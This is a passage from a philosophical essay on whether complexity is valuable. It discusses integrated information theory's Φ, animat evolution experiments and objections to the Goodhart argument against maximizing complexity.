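The formula has changed several times. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), gives a fairly simple version. For a system divided into two parts, A and B,

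Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

EI(A→B), the effective information from A to B, measures, in bits, how much B's next state varies when A's present state is random and B's is fixed. Two switches that each copy the other's last position have a Φ of 2 bits, because setting either one at random makes the other's next position random. If each switch keeps its own position instead, Φ is zero.

Larger systems can be divided in many ways, and Φ is measured across the division where the least information flows. Lopsided divisions always appear to carry little information, so Tononi adjusts for the size of the smaller part before comparing divisions. A system therefore has a low Φ if little information flows between two of its parts, however active each part is. Tononi expects Φ to be large for the human brain and smaller for most electronic devices, which engineers build from separate modules.

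### Simple machines with enormous Φ

Aaronson found that it is easy to design something simple with a high Φ. His first example is a machine that only does multiplication. It holds a list of n whole numbers, each from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime, and multiplies the list by a fixed grid of numbers called a Vandermonde matrix. The result mixes the inputs as thoroughly as possible. CD and DVD players rely on similar arithmetic to correct errors, because it spreads each piece of data over many others. A version of this machine has

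Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p

which is half of all the information it holds. With n around 10¹⁴, which Aaronson thinks existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for the human brain. Yet the machine does nothing that he would call intelligent, let alone conscious.

He got this result with a trick that an engineer whose pay depended on Φ could also use. With the original matrix, every division ties for weakest, so the definition doesn't settle which one to use, and Φ could be anything from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p. He then kept half of the matrix's rows and used each twice. This made the machine less integrated but left one division clearly the weakest, which gave Φ a definite and very high value.

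Each output of this machine depends on every input, so giving each dependence its own wire would take an impractical amount of wiring. Aaronson's second example needs only about three wires per logic gate, a component that turns inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. He connects the gates in an expander graph, a sparse network in which every group of gates has wires to a larger group, up to the size of the whole network. Such networks can be any size, and Φ can grow in proportion to the number of gates.

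Aaronson accepts that Φ may be a decent rule of thumb for finding the brain regions associated with consciousness. He also accepts that a high Φ may be necessary for consciousness, and denies only that it is sufficient.

### Tononi's reply and the dispute since

In a 14-page reply, Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further, saying that even a flat square grid of XOR gates is conscious. (An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ.) Aaronson points out in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Φ for such a grid grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, so it has no upper limit, while a single line of gates has a tiny Φ at any length.

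Tononi compared Aaronson's appeal to common sense with the old certainty that the sun goes round the earth. He argued that a theory of consciousness should be tested against facts about the brain. The cerebellum, for example, has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion, but removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness. IIT can explain this because there are no sideways connections between the cerebellum's basic modules. Tononi also argued that the experience of looking at a blank wall seems empty but includes many positions and distances. He thinks a grid is the kind of mechanism that could produce them.

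Aaronson replied that a theory has to get the clearest cases right before anyone trusts it with hard ones. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, people would replace the thermometer. He also pointed out that nobody has observed the cerebellum to lack experience. People assume this by the same common sense they use to judge that a grid feels nothing, so Tononi can't rely on common sense about the cerebellum and reject it about the grid. Looking at a rope also involves positions and distances, yet under IIT a line of gates is not conscious.

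Tononi could answer that the cerebellum is evidence only about the consciousness people can report, which IIT correctly places in the cortex. That is a fair defence, but it means the evidence concerns human brains and gives little reason to trust IIT's claims about grids.

Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, still hold that the structure of causes and effects within a system accounts for every property of its experience. They also argue that today's computers would experience nothing even if they did everything people do. Their theory therefore implies that a large enough grid would be conscious, but an ordinary computer that perfectly simulated a person would not.

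*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) defends much of IIT, but the researchers don't want to call the grid highly conscious. They suggest describing consciousness with several quantities, such as the average Φ over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex their structure is. A grid whose gates are all inactive would score high only on average Φ, because its state never changes and its experience would be of an empty space in which no time passed. They conclude that it would have only a minimal form of consciousness, however large it was.

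This works better for an idle grid than for Aaronson's multiplying machine. If the machine fed each result back in as the next input, as he suggests, its state would normally keep changing. Barrett and colleagues would then need to show that its experience had a very simple structure. Tononi and Boly might also object to the word "minimal", since they think even an experience of pure darkness and silence is immensely rich.

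Barrett and colleagues also point out that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. The formulas require a system's next state to depend only on its present one, but in the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones. Researchers therefore use proxies for Φ, and the most successful is the perturbational complexity index. When researchers tried several proxies on the same simple models, some often rose while others fell. Anyone trying to maximize a brain's Φ would in practice have to choose one of these proxies to maximize, and might lower the others by doing so.

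Experiments on people haven't settled the dispute, and none could show directly whether a grid feels anything. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* (*Nature*, 2025) compared IIT with a theory that links consciousness to information being broadcast widely in the brain, and the results challenged both theories. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that 124 experts had signed an open letter criticizing the experiment and calling IIT pseudoscience.

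### The parallel with value

The dispute over Φ has much the same structure as the one over complexity and value.

| | Φ and consciousness | Complexity and value |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Brain measures inspired by IIT are higher in waking than in dreamless sleep | People seem to rank living things in the same order for value and complexity |
| Strong claim | Φ is the quantity of consciousness | Complexity is what makes things good |
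| Counterexample | An enormous grid of logic gates | The stored results of a century of pointless calculation |
| Accept the result | The grid is conscious | The stored results have final value |
| Change the measure | Use other quantities besides Φ | Replace logical depth with something better |
| Weaker claim | Φ helps explain consciousness in some settings | Complexity indicates value within its natural range |

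Barrett and colleagues call the two claims about consciousness "strong" and "weak" IIT. They note that the brain-complexity results fit both, just as the ranking of living things fits both claims about complexity.

Neither counterexample will persuade someone who is already sure of the strong claim. If Φ is consciousness, a person who builds a vast grid has created a vast amount of consciousness, and no proxy has failed. Tononi and Aaronson disagree about whether the grid has any experience, which presumably has a true answer even if nobody can find it. The dispute over the stored calculation is different, because two people could agree on every such fact about it and still disagree about whether it was good.

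Even if the grid is conscious, it may not have much value. Barrett and colleagues doubt that IIT can capture the capacity for suffering, and an experience of empty space might be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Someone who maximized Φ for the sake of happiness could therefore create a great deal of consciousness without any happiness.

### Selecting for a task and recording Φ

Aaronson designed his machines to have a high Φ. Experiments with animats, simulated creatures whose brains are small networks of logic gates, show how Φ changes when nobody is trying to raise it. Each animat's genome determines its wiring. A program copies the genomes of the more successful animats, adds random mutations and repeats this for thousands of generations.

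In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (2011), Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues evolved animats to get through a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. A signal in each doorway shows which way the next door lies, but it disappears once the animat leaves, so a good animat has to remember it. The animats' brains had only 12 elements, four of them internal. The team ran 64 separate experiments of 50,000 generations each, selecting only for progress through the maze, and recorded Φ along the way.

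Among the 64 final animats, the best measure of integrated information had a correlation of 0.94 with success in the maze. Much of this correlation may reflect the difference between animats that had evolved a memory for the signal and those that had not. The best animat reached 88 percent of the maximum score, close to the 93 percent reached by a hand-written controller.

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, varied the difficulty of a task in which animats catch some falling blocks and avoid others. They ran 50 experiments of 60,000 generations for each of four tasks. The last column shows how closely Φ followed success over an average run.

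| Widths of blocks to catch | Widths of blocks to avoid | Average final success | Correlation of Φ with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 |

The first task requires the least memory, because a block of width 3 can activate both of the animat's sensors at once and a block of width 1 cannot. Thirteen runs produced animats that did this task perfectly, and seven of those had a Φ of zero. The last task requires the animat to combine what it sensed over at least three time steps. All eight animats that scored above 90 percent on it had some integration.

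Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, explain that integrated brains did better because they could fit more mechanisms into the same number of elements and connections. The link between Φ and success therefore depends partly on parts being scarce. The animats had only four internal elements. An engineer with thousands might solve the same task with separate modules, which Albantakis and colleagues say are much simpler to design.

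They also found that animats with fewer or less reliable sensors or motors evolved larger integrated structures, because they had to rely more on memory. Someone who wanted more integration could therefore get it by disabling a sensor, although this would make the animat's task harder.

Another study of maze-running animats has its main result in its title, *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*. We should expect this minimum to rise with fitness if complexity is necessary for success.

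Later work with groups of animats suggests that the environment also affects Φ. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020) found that Φ was significantly lower when an animat's success did not depend on interactions with others.

### Rewarding the measure itself

Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, went further and rewarded animats for eight measures of their brains, one at a time, as well as for their performance. They ran 128 experiments of 10,000 generations for each condition and calculated fitness as

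fitness = 1.1^performance × (measure / highest possible value + 1)

The bonus can at most double an animat's fitness. That is worth about seven more points of performance, since 1.1⁷ is about 1.95.

One task was again to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. In the other, the animats received only a signal that alternated between 0 and 1, and had to output 500 zeros and ones that a compression program could not shorten much. The table compares animats given each bonus with animats selected for performance alone.

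| What earned the bonus | Catching blocks | Unpredictable digits |
|---|---|---|
| A long genome | Better | Better |
| A simplified form of Φ | Better | Better |
| Long paths through the network | Better | Better |
| Internal information about the surroundings | Better | Not applicable |
| Few connections | Better | Worse |
| Many connections | Worse | Better |
| Predictive information (two versions) | Worse | Worse |

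The bonuses for structure probably helped by preserving mutations that were not useful yet. A mutation may improve the structure of an animat's brain without helping the animat catch more blocks until another mutation builds on it. Selection for performance alone can easily lose the first mutation, and animats often get stuck at about 80 percent of the maximum score.

The success of long genomes is surprising, because genome length is a poor guide to complexity in onions and ferns. A longer genome gave the animats room for more logic gates, and selection for performance could then favour useful ones. This suggests that even a crude measure of complexity can help when people reward it together with what they want.

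The bonuses for few and many connections had opposite effects in the two tasks, although the paper's conclusion lists many connections among the generally helpful measures. The tested versions of predictive information measure how well present sensor readings predict the next readings or the animat's next movements. They favour quick reactions, so they were a bad fit for tasks that need memory. Schossau and colleagues report that others had used predictive information with minor success in agents that learn during their lifetimes.

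They then selected for each measure alone, ignoring performance, and the chosen measure rose as expected. In the digit task, only the simplified Φ had a detectable effect on performance, and it was small. So Φ was useful as a bonus in that task but nearly useless as the only goal. Selecting for Φ alone favors animats with high Φ even if they perform poorly, while such animats score badly when performance also counts.

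The digit task also shows how a measure of complexity can differ from its proxy. Performance depended on how well a standard program could compress the output, which is a common proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. But the animats contained no source of randomness, so a description of a network was enough to reproduce its digits. If a small network produced a very long output, the program could fail to compress it even though its Kolmogorov complexity was low.

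These early experiments test much weaker optimization than Aaronson's machines represent. Calculating Φ exactly is essentially infeasible for brains of more than 24 elements, and for the roundworm *C. elegans* it would require checking about 10⁴⁵⁷ divisions. Schossau and colleagues therefore considered only the division into single elements. They call the result a very good approximation, but Edlund and colleagues note that it can be higher or lower than Φ. With such small brains and a limited bonus, the animats had little opportunity to evolve anything like a vast grid of gates.

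Performance is also a poor proxy for value. As far as anyone knows, catching a block doesn't make an animat's life better, and an animat that caught blocks perfectly with a Φ of zero did its task as well as one with a complicated brain. The experiments are therefore evidence only about when complexity accompanies competence at a task.

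## Objections to the Goodhart argument

According to the Goodhart argument, maximizing complexity could destroy the happiness, knowledge and other goods that accompany it in nature. Someone who values complexity can object that the argument assumes its conclusion, that it relies on human judgements that may fail at extremes too, that it would count equally against happiness, or that hardly anyone wants to maximize complexity.

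### The argument assumes a gap

Goodhart's law applies only if the proxy U differs from the true value V. Kelly's dissertation, *A Theory of the Good*, argues that richness and the good seem to be the same thing, because each is the proper object of love. He adds that neither pleasure nor pain is good or bad in itself. If he is right, richness is value itself, so Goodhart's law doesn't apply to it, and a maximizer who replaced every happy mind with something richer would have improved the world.

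Kelly's premise about love is doubtful. Parents don't usually love a child more at twenty than at two, although she has become a much more complex person. Kelly could answer that love should go to what deserves it, not to whatever people happen to love. But anyone who doubts that richness makes things good will also doubt that it makes them deserve love.

Goodhart's law can't settle this dispute. In *All I know is Goodhart*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong works out how much a person already assumes by expecting a proxy to do harm. Let W = V − U be the part of value that complexity misses, with everything on one scale. If maximizing complexity leaves the world worse than some default, then

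W(default) − W(maximized) > U(maximized) − U(default)

Optimizing for complexity reduces overall value only if the part of value that complexity doesn't capture falls by more than complexity rises. Anyone who predicts this has already assumed that something besides complexity matters, so the prediction can't be their reason for believing it.

The reasons not to value complexity for its own sake have to come from outside Goodhart's law, and the best one is that agony is bad however complex it is. Once someone accepts a reason like this, Goodhart's law explains why the mistake was easy to miss. In nature, people who valued complexity and people who valued happy minds would nearly always have made the same choices, so experience rarely gave either group a reason to reconsider.

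The law also explains why the mistake could lose so much value. In the earlier energy example, minds produce 500 units of complexity and 100 of value, while computers produce 600 units of complexity and no value. Suppose someone thinks that complexity is probably the only good but may be only an indicator, and scores each outcome as a fraction of the best outcome under each view. If complexity is the only good, choosing minds loses a sixth of the possible value. If it is only an indicator, choosing computers loses all of it. Minds are therefore the better choice unless the person is more than about 86 percent sure that complexity is the only good. If the computers produced 501 units of complexity instead of 600, that threshold would rise to 99.8 percent.

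These thresholds depend on the assumption that the best outcome is equally good on either view, and a committed defender could reject that assumption. But they give even a fairly confident defender a reason not to maximize.

### Human judgement may also fail at the extremes

The verdict that a complex world without minds would be worthless depends on human judgement, which also developed within the natural range. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, argues that moral concepts diverge at extremes much as measures do. His first example is happiness. Scandinavian countries score highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries score highest on positive emotion, and African countries score highest on how meaningful people find their lives.

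Children learn the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Every definition of happiness applies to those cases in the same way, so two people can learn slightly different concepts and not notice until they consider a less clear case, such as whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but would disagree sharply about how to redesign the universe. He compares their theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite sides of the map. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extreme optimization would remain a problem even for an AI system whose judgements of value perfectly matched a human's.

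In the cases that shaped people's judgement, complexity, consciousness and welfare mostly occurred together, so people may have learned to care about consciousness even though complexity was also important. This weakens the verdict that Bostrom's society of brilliant machines that feel nothing would be worthless. People should be less sure of that verdict than they are that a burn hurts.

But the objection doesn't give anyone a reason to build the society, because if people can't reliably judge such a place, they are just as unreliable when they find the machines' achievements magnificent. The objection also doesn't weaken the evidence from ordinary life. People know grief and pain well, and those are enough to refute the view that only complexity matters. The objection mainly protects the weaker claim that complexity has some value even when nobody experiences it.

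Alexander says the problem arises only for people who, like him, think ethics depends on their own conception of morality. Someone who believes in moral facts can say there is a right answer about the machine society, even if human intuition is poor evidence of it. For someone who doesn't, there may be no answer. V would then be undefined in such extreme cases, and it would make no sense to ask whether the maximizer had succeeded.

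Unreliable judgement is a reason for caution when a choice is irreversible. Suppose the present world is worth 100, and a machine world that would permanently replace it is equally likely to be worth 300 or nothing. Replacing the present world immediately has an expected value of 150, which is more than the value of keeping it. But if people could first find out what the machine world was worth, they would replace the present one only if the answer was 300, and the expected value would be 200. Waiting to find out is therefore better as long as the delay loses less than 50 in value.

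This calculation assumes that people would learn something by waiting. They might discover whether the machines were conscious, but no experiment could show whether unconscious complexity is good. If nobody could ever learn more, the same numbers would favour replacing the world at once. But the numbers would then deserve little trust, because the equal odds come from the kind of judgement that is unreliable if the objection is right.

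A commenter on Alexander's essay suggests a rule that doesn't require estimating how likely each theory of value is to be true. People would take several theories, scale them to agree in ordinary cases, and choose the plan with the highest minimum score. In the energy example, if five units of complexity count as one unit of value, the world of minds scores 100 on both theories. The world of computers scores 120 if complexity is the good and 0 if it is only an indicator, so the rule favours the world of minds. However, with enough theories, almost any change will look terrible on at least one of them.

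### The same argument applies to happiness

Kelly could use Goodhart's law against hedonists. Someone who maximized happiness might fill the world with identical contented minds that knew nothing and had no friends. A hedonist would think that nothing valuable had been lost, while Kelly would say that happiness was only a proxy for richness. And if Hurka is right that goods are immensely varied, any goal that includes only one of them is incomplete.

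Defenders of the Goodhart argument should concede that the law doesn't favour one theory of value over another and applies to anyone who might be wrong about V. But some single goals are riskier than others. Happiness requires a mind to feel it, whereas a computer can produce logical depth without one. A misguided maximizer of happiness would at least make somebody happy, provided its goal was happiness itself and not, say, high survey scores.

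One can also doubt that imperfect goals do much harm. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong separates two claims that people often confuse. It is trivially true that maximizing a proxy produces less value than maximizing value itself, but the claim that value will eventually fall as the proxy rises needs an argument.

To show why, he imagines that the true value is not V but

V′ = 2U − V

The numbers in this table are invented.

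| Complexity U | Value V | Alternative value V′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 18 | 22 |
| 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 15 | 65 |

Complexity might only indicate value (V) or be value itself (V′). If ordinary things have a complexity of 10 or less, and V and V′ both equal complexity in that range, then studying ordinary things can't show which is the real value. But raising complexity to 40 lowers V and greatly increases V′. Armstrong concludes that anyone who expects harm from raising complexity that far must know something special about V.

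V′ is artificial, but Armstrong also gives a more natural case, in which someone who cares about total welfare uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. As a commenter points out, if the worst-off person's welfare rose without limit, the average would have to rise without limit too. Complexity could also have a reverse Goodhart effect if the value of a mind rose with the square of its complexity. A mind far more complex than ours might enjoy goods that we can't imagine, as a dog can't imagine mathematics. A defender of complexity can reasonably hope for this, as long as the extra complexity goes into minds.

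The same commenter explains why harm or uselessness is still the better default expectation. A correlation in ordinary cases is not by itself a reason to expect one in very different cases. Without some further reason, we should expect value to move back towards its average as the maximizer moves away from ordinary cases. There is such a reason for V′, because its definition includes U. Similarly, the laws of physics connect an object's mass to its number of protons and neutrons, so the two remain correlated far beyond everyday cases.

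The best-understood connection between complexity and value is that minds seem to need complex brains. Making more minds will therefore add complexity, but someone could also add complexity without making any, so this connection doesn't ensure that pursuing complexity will produce value.

### When maximizing a proxy does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when optimizing a measure too far is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. Regressional Goodhart need not be either. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* even denies that it is a case of Goodhart's law, using the example of choosing basketball players by height. The tallest player may not be the best, but if taller players are still better on average, height is as good a measure as before.

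An example from the discussion of *All I know is Goodhart* shows how useful optimization can become harmful. In terms of complexity, suppose that

value = complexity + 2 × welfare

and that resources limit the sum of complexity and welfare to 20. The world begins with a complexity of 2 and a welfare of 10, so its value is 22. Some resources are unused, so a maximizer can raise complexity to 10 without reducing welfare, and value rises to 30. After that, each extra unit of complexity costs a unit of welfare. When complexity reaches 20, welfare is zero and value is 20, slightly less than at the start.

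In this example, the harm occurs even though complexity is good in itself. The harm depends on a unit of welfare being worth more than a unit of complexity, and on both needing the same resources. If a unit of welfare were worth only half as much as a unit of complexity, total value would rise from 7 to 20.

Neth looks for more general conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed one called Compactness, which roughly means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually running out of resources or falling below any chosen level of value. Neth objects that Compactness excludes every theory on which value has a lower limit. Kelly's theory is one of these, because nothing can have less than zero richness. Yet someone who maximized a poor measure of richness could still do harm by Kelly's standard.

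Neth prefers two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible world contains more than the minimum of something that the proxy ignores. If it does, maximizing the proxy cannot lead to a best possible world. Actual Balance, discussed earlier in connection with preservation, is stronger because it compares the outcome with the present world instead of a best possible one.

Neth also defines a loss for each condition. The ideal proxy loss is the value of the best possible world minus the value of the world that the proxy leads to. The actual proxy loss uses the present world instead of the best possible one. In his example of happiness and beauty, maximizing happiness has an ideal loss of about 2.4. Its actual loss is 1.75 if the present world is worth 6, but −0.25, a small gain, if the present world is worth 4.

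Neither condition requires exact measurements of value. Minimal Balance requires agreement only on which worlds would be best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking. This makes the conditions easier to apply to forests and friendships, whose value has no unit.

Marklund and colleagues study the case in which the present world is far better than the usual result of maximizing an arbitrary goal. In their illustration, an untrained robot merely falls over, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. They calculate how much information about true value a goal must contain to be safe:

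information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that any particular outcome is attainable, averaged over the possible environments. D measures, in bits, how far the required level of value exceeds what arbitrary goals achieve. If the required level is 0.5 and arbitrary goals achieve about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe goal needs at least 4 million bits. The definition of logical depth fits on a page, so it contains far less information.

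Kelly could reject this calculation because the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. That assumption rules out a short rule that gets every case right. His theory is such a rule, so the theorem, like the rest of the Goodhart argument, cannot refute it.

Imperfect values may not be ruinous, even in a very powerful agent. A woman might want her brother to have a good life by his own standards without understanding those standards perfectly. If she became vastly more intelligent, most people would expect her to look after him well, but he would have good reason to dread the change if every imperfection became disastrous with enough power. She also wouldn't score a trillion plans for his life and carry out the highest-scoring one, because she would realize that such a search tends to find plans she has misjudged.

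One reply is that evolution shaped people to care about their relatives, and a machine or a theory would have no such history. This explains where the sister's concern came from but not why it would survive a great increase in power. If her concern can survive despite its imperfections, it doesn't need to be perfect to survive. A better reply is that nobody has seen a person gain that much power, so the prediction about her extrapolates from ordinary siblings to an extreme case, which Alexander warns against.

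Even so, the example is a fair objection to the claim that any error in a goal leads to disaster. It is less reassuring about complexity as a goal, because the sister cares about her brother's welfare itself, even if she understands it imperfectly. If she cared only about how complex his life was, she might give him endless complications. Someone who thinks complexity is one good among several, and who also cares how people fare, is much more like the sister than someone who thinks only complexity matters.

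### Most defenders of complexity are not maximizers

A theory of what is good doesn't by itself imply that anyone should produce as much of it as possible. That conclusion requires something like the basic form of consequentialism described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which whether an action is right depends only on whether its consequences are better than those of the alternatives. People who reject consequentialism can respond to good things in other ways. For example, a curator who loves medieval manuscripts protects and studies them without trying to have more of them made.

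The main defenders of complexity differ in how close they come to maximizing it.

| Position | Role of complexity | Committed to maximizing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leibniz | Simple laws and rich phenomena make a world more perfect | No, except that God chooses the best world, which should also contain the most happiness |
| Nozick | Organic unity accounts for most final value | No, people should care for valuable things and not destroy them |
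| Kelly | Richness accounts for all value | Only if he adds consequentialism |
| Defenders of complexity with a function | It is at least part of what makes life valuable | No |
| Schmidhuber | The universe's growing complexity is beautiful | No, he admires the trend without making it a duty |
| Vidal and Delahaye | People should preserve, increase and promote organized complexity | Yes, in the utilitarian version they suggest |

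The Goodhart argument therefore does not apply to most of these positions as they stand. Nozick can admire an intricate forest without wanting to build anything more intricate. Kelly's position is more vulnerable to it, because he recognizes no good besides richness. If he also thought that people should always do the most good, he would have to prefer a lifeless world to ours if the lifeless one were richer.

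Vidal and Delahaye are the most vulnerable to the Goodhart argument. They write each of their five goals as something to maximize, and they suggest that the growth of organized complexity could serve as a utility function. Their duty to preserve complex things does not firmly limit their duty to create more. When they consider whether a murderer deserves respect because he is so complex, they answer that preserving sometimes matters less than augmenting or promoting. Similar reasoning could justify clearing a forest to make room for computers that produced more depth. They could object that the forest would take very long to replace, and they admit that it is hard to foresee which actions will increase complexity. Those are good reasons to hesitate, but they don't rule out that clearing the forest would be right.

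Other defenders may add conditions. They could value complexity only when it has a function, but that would still include the Bitcoin blockchain. They could value it only when it is part of a conscious experience, which excludes the blockchain but not complex agony. They could also require it to do good on balance. This excludes every bad case, but it relies on a separate standard of what is good.

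Adding exceptions one at a time is also unreliable when someone is maximizing complexity. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can usually repair a goal after discovering how it fails, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A complexity maximizer that had to avoid storing pointless calculations might find an equally pointless structure that nobody had excluded. People who only want to protect existing forests don't have this problem, since they aren't searching for new forms of complexity.
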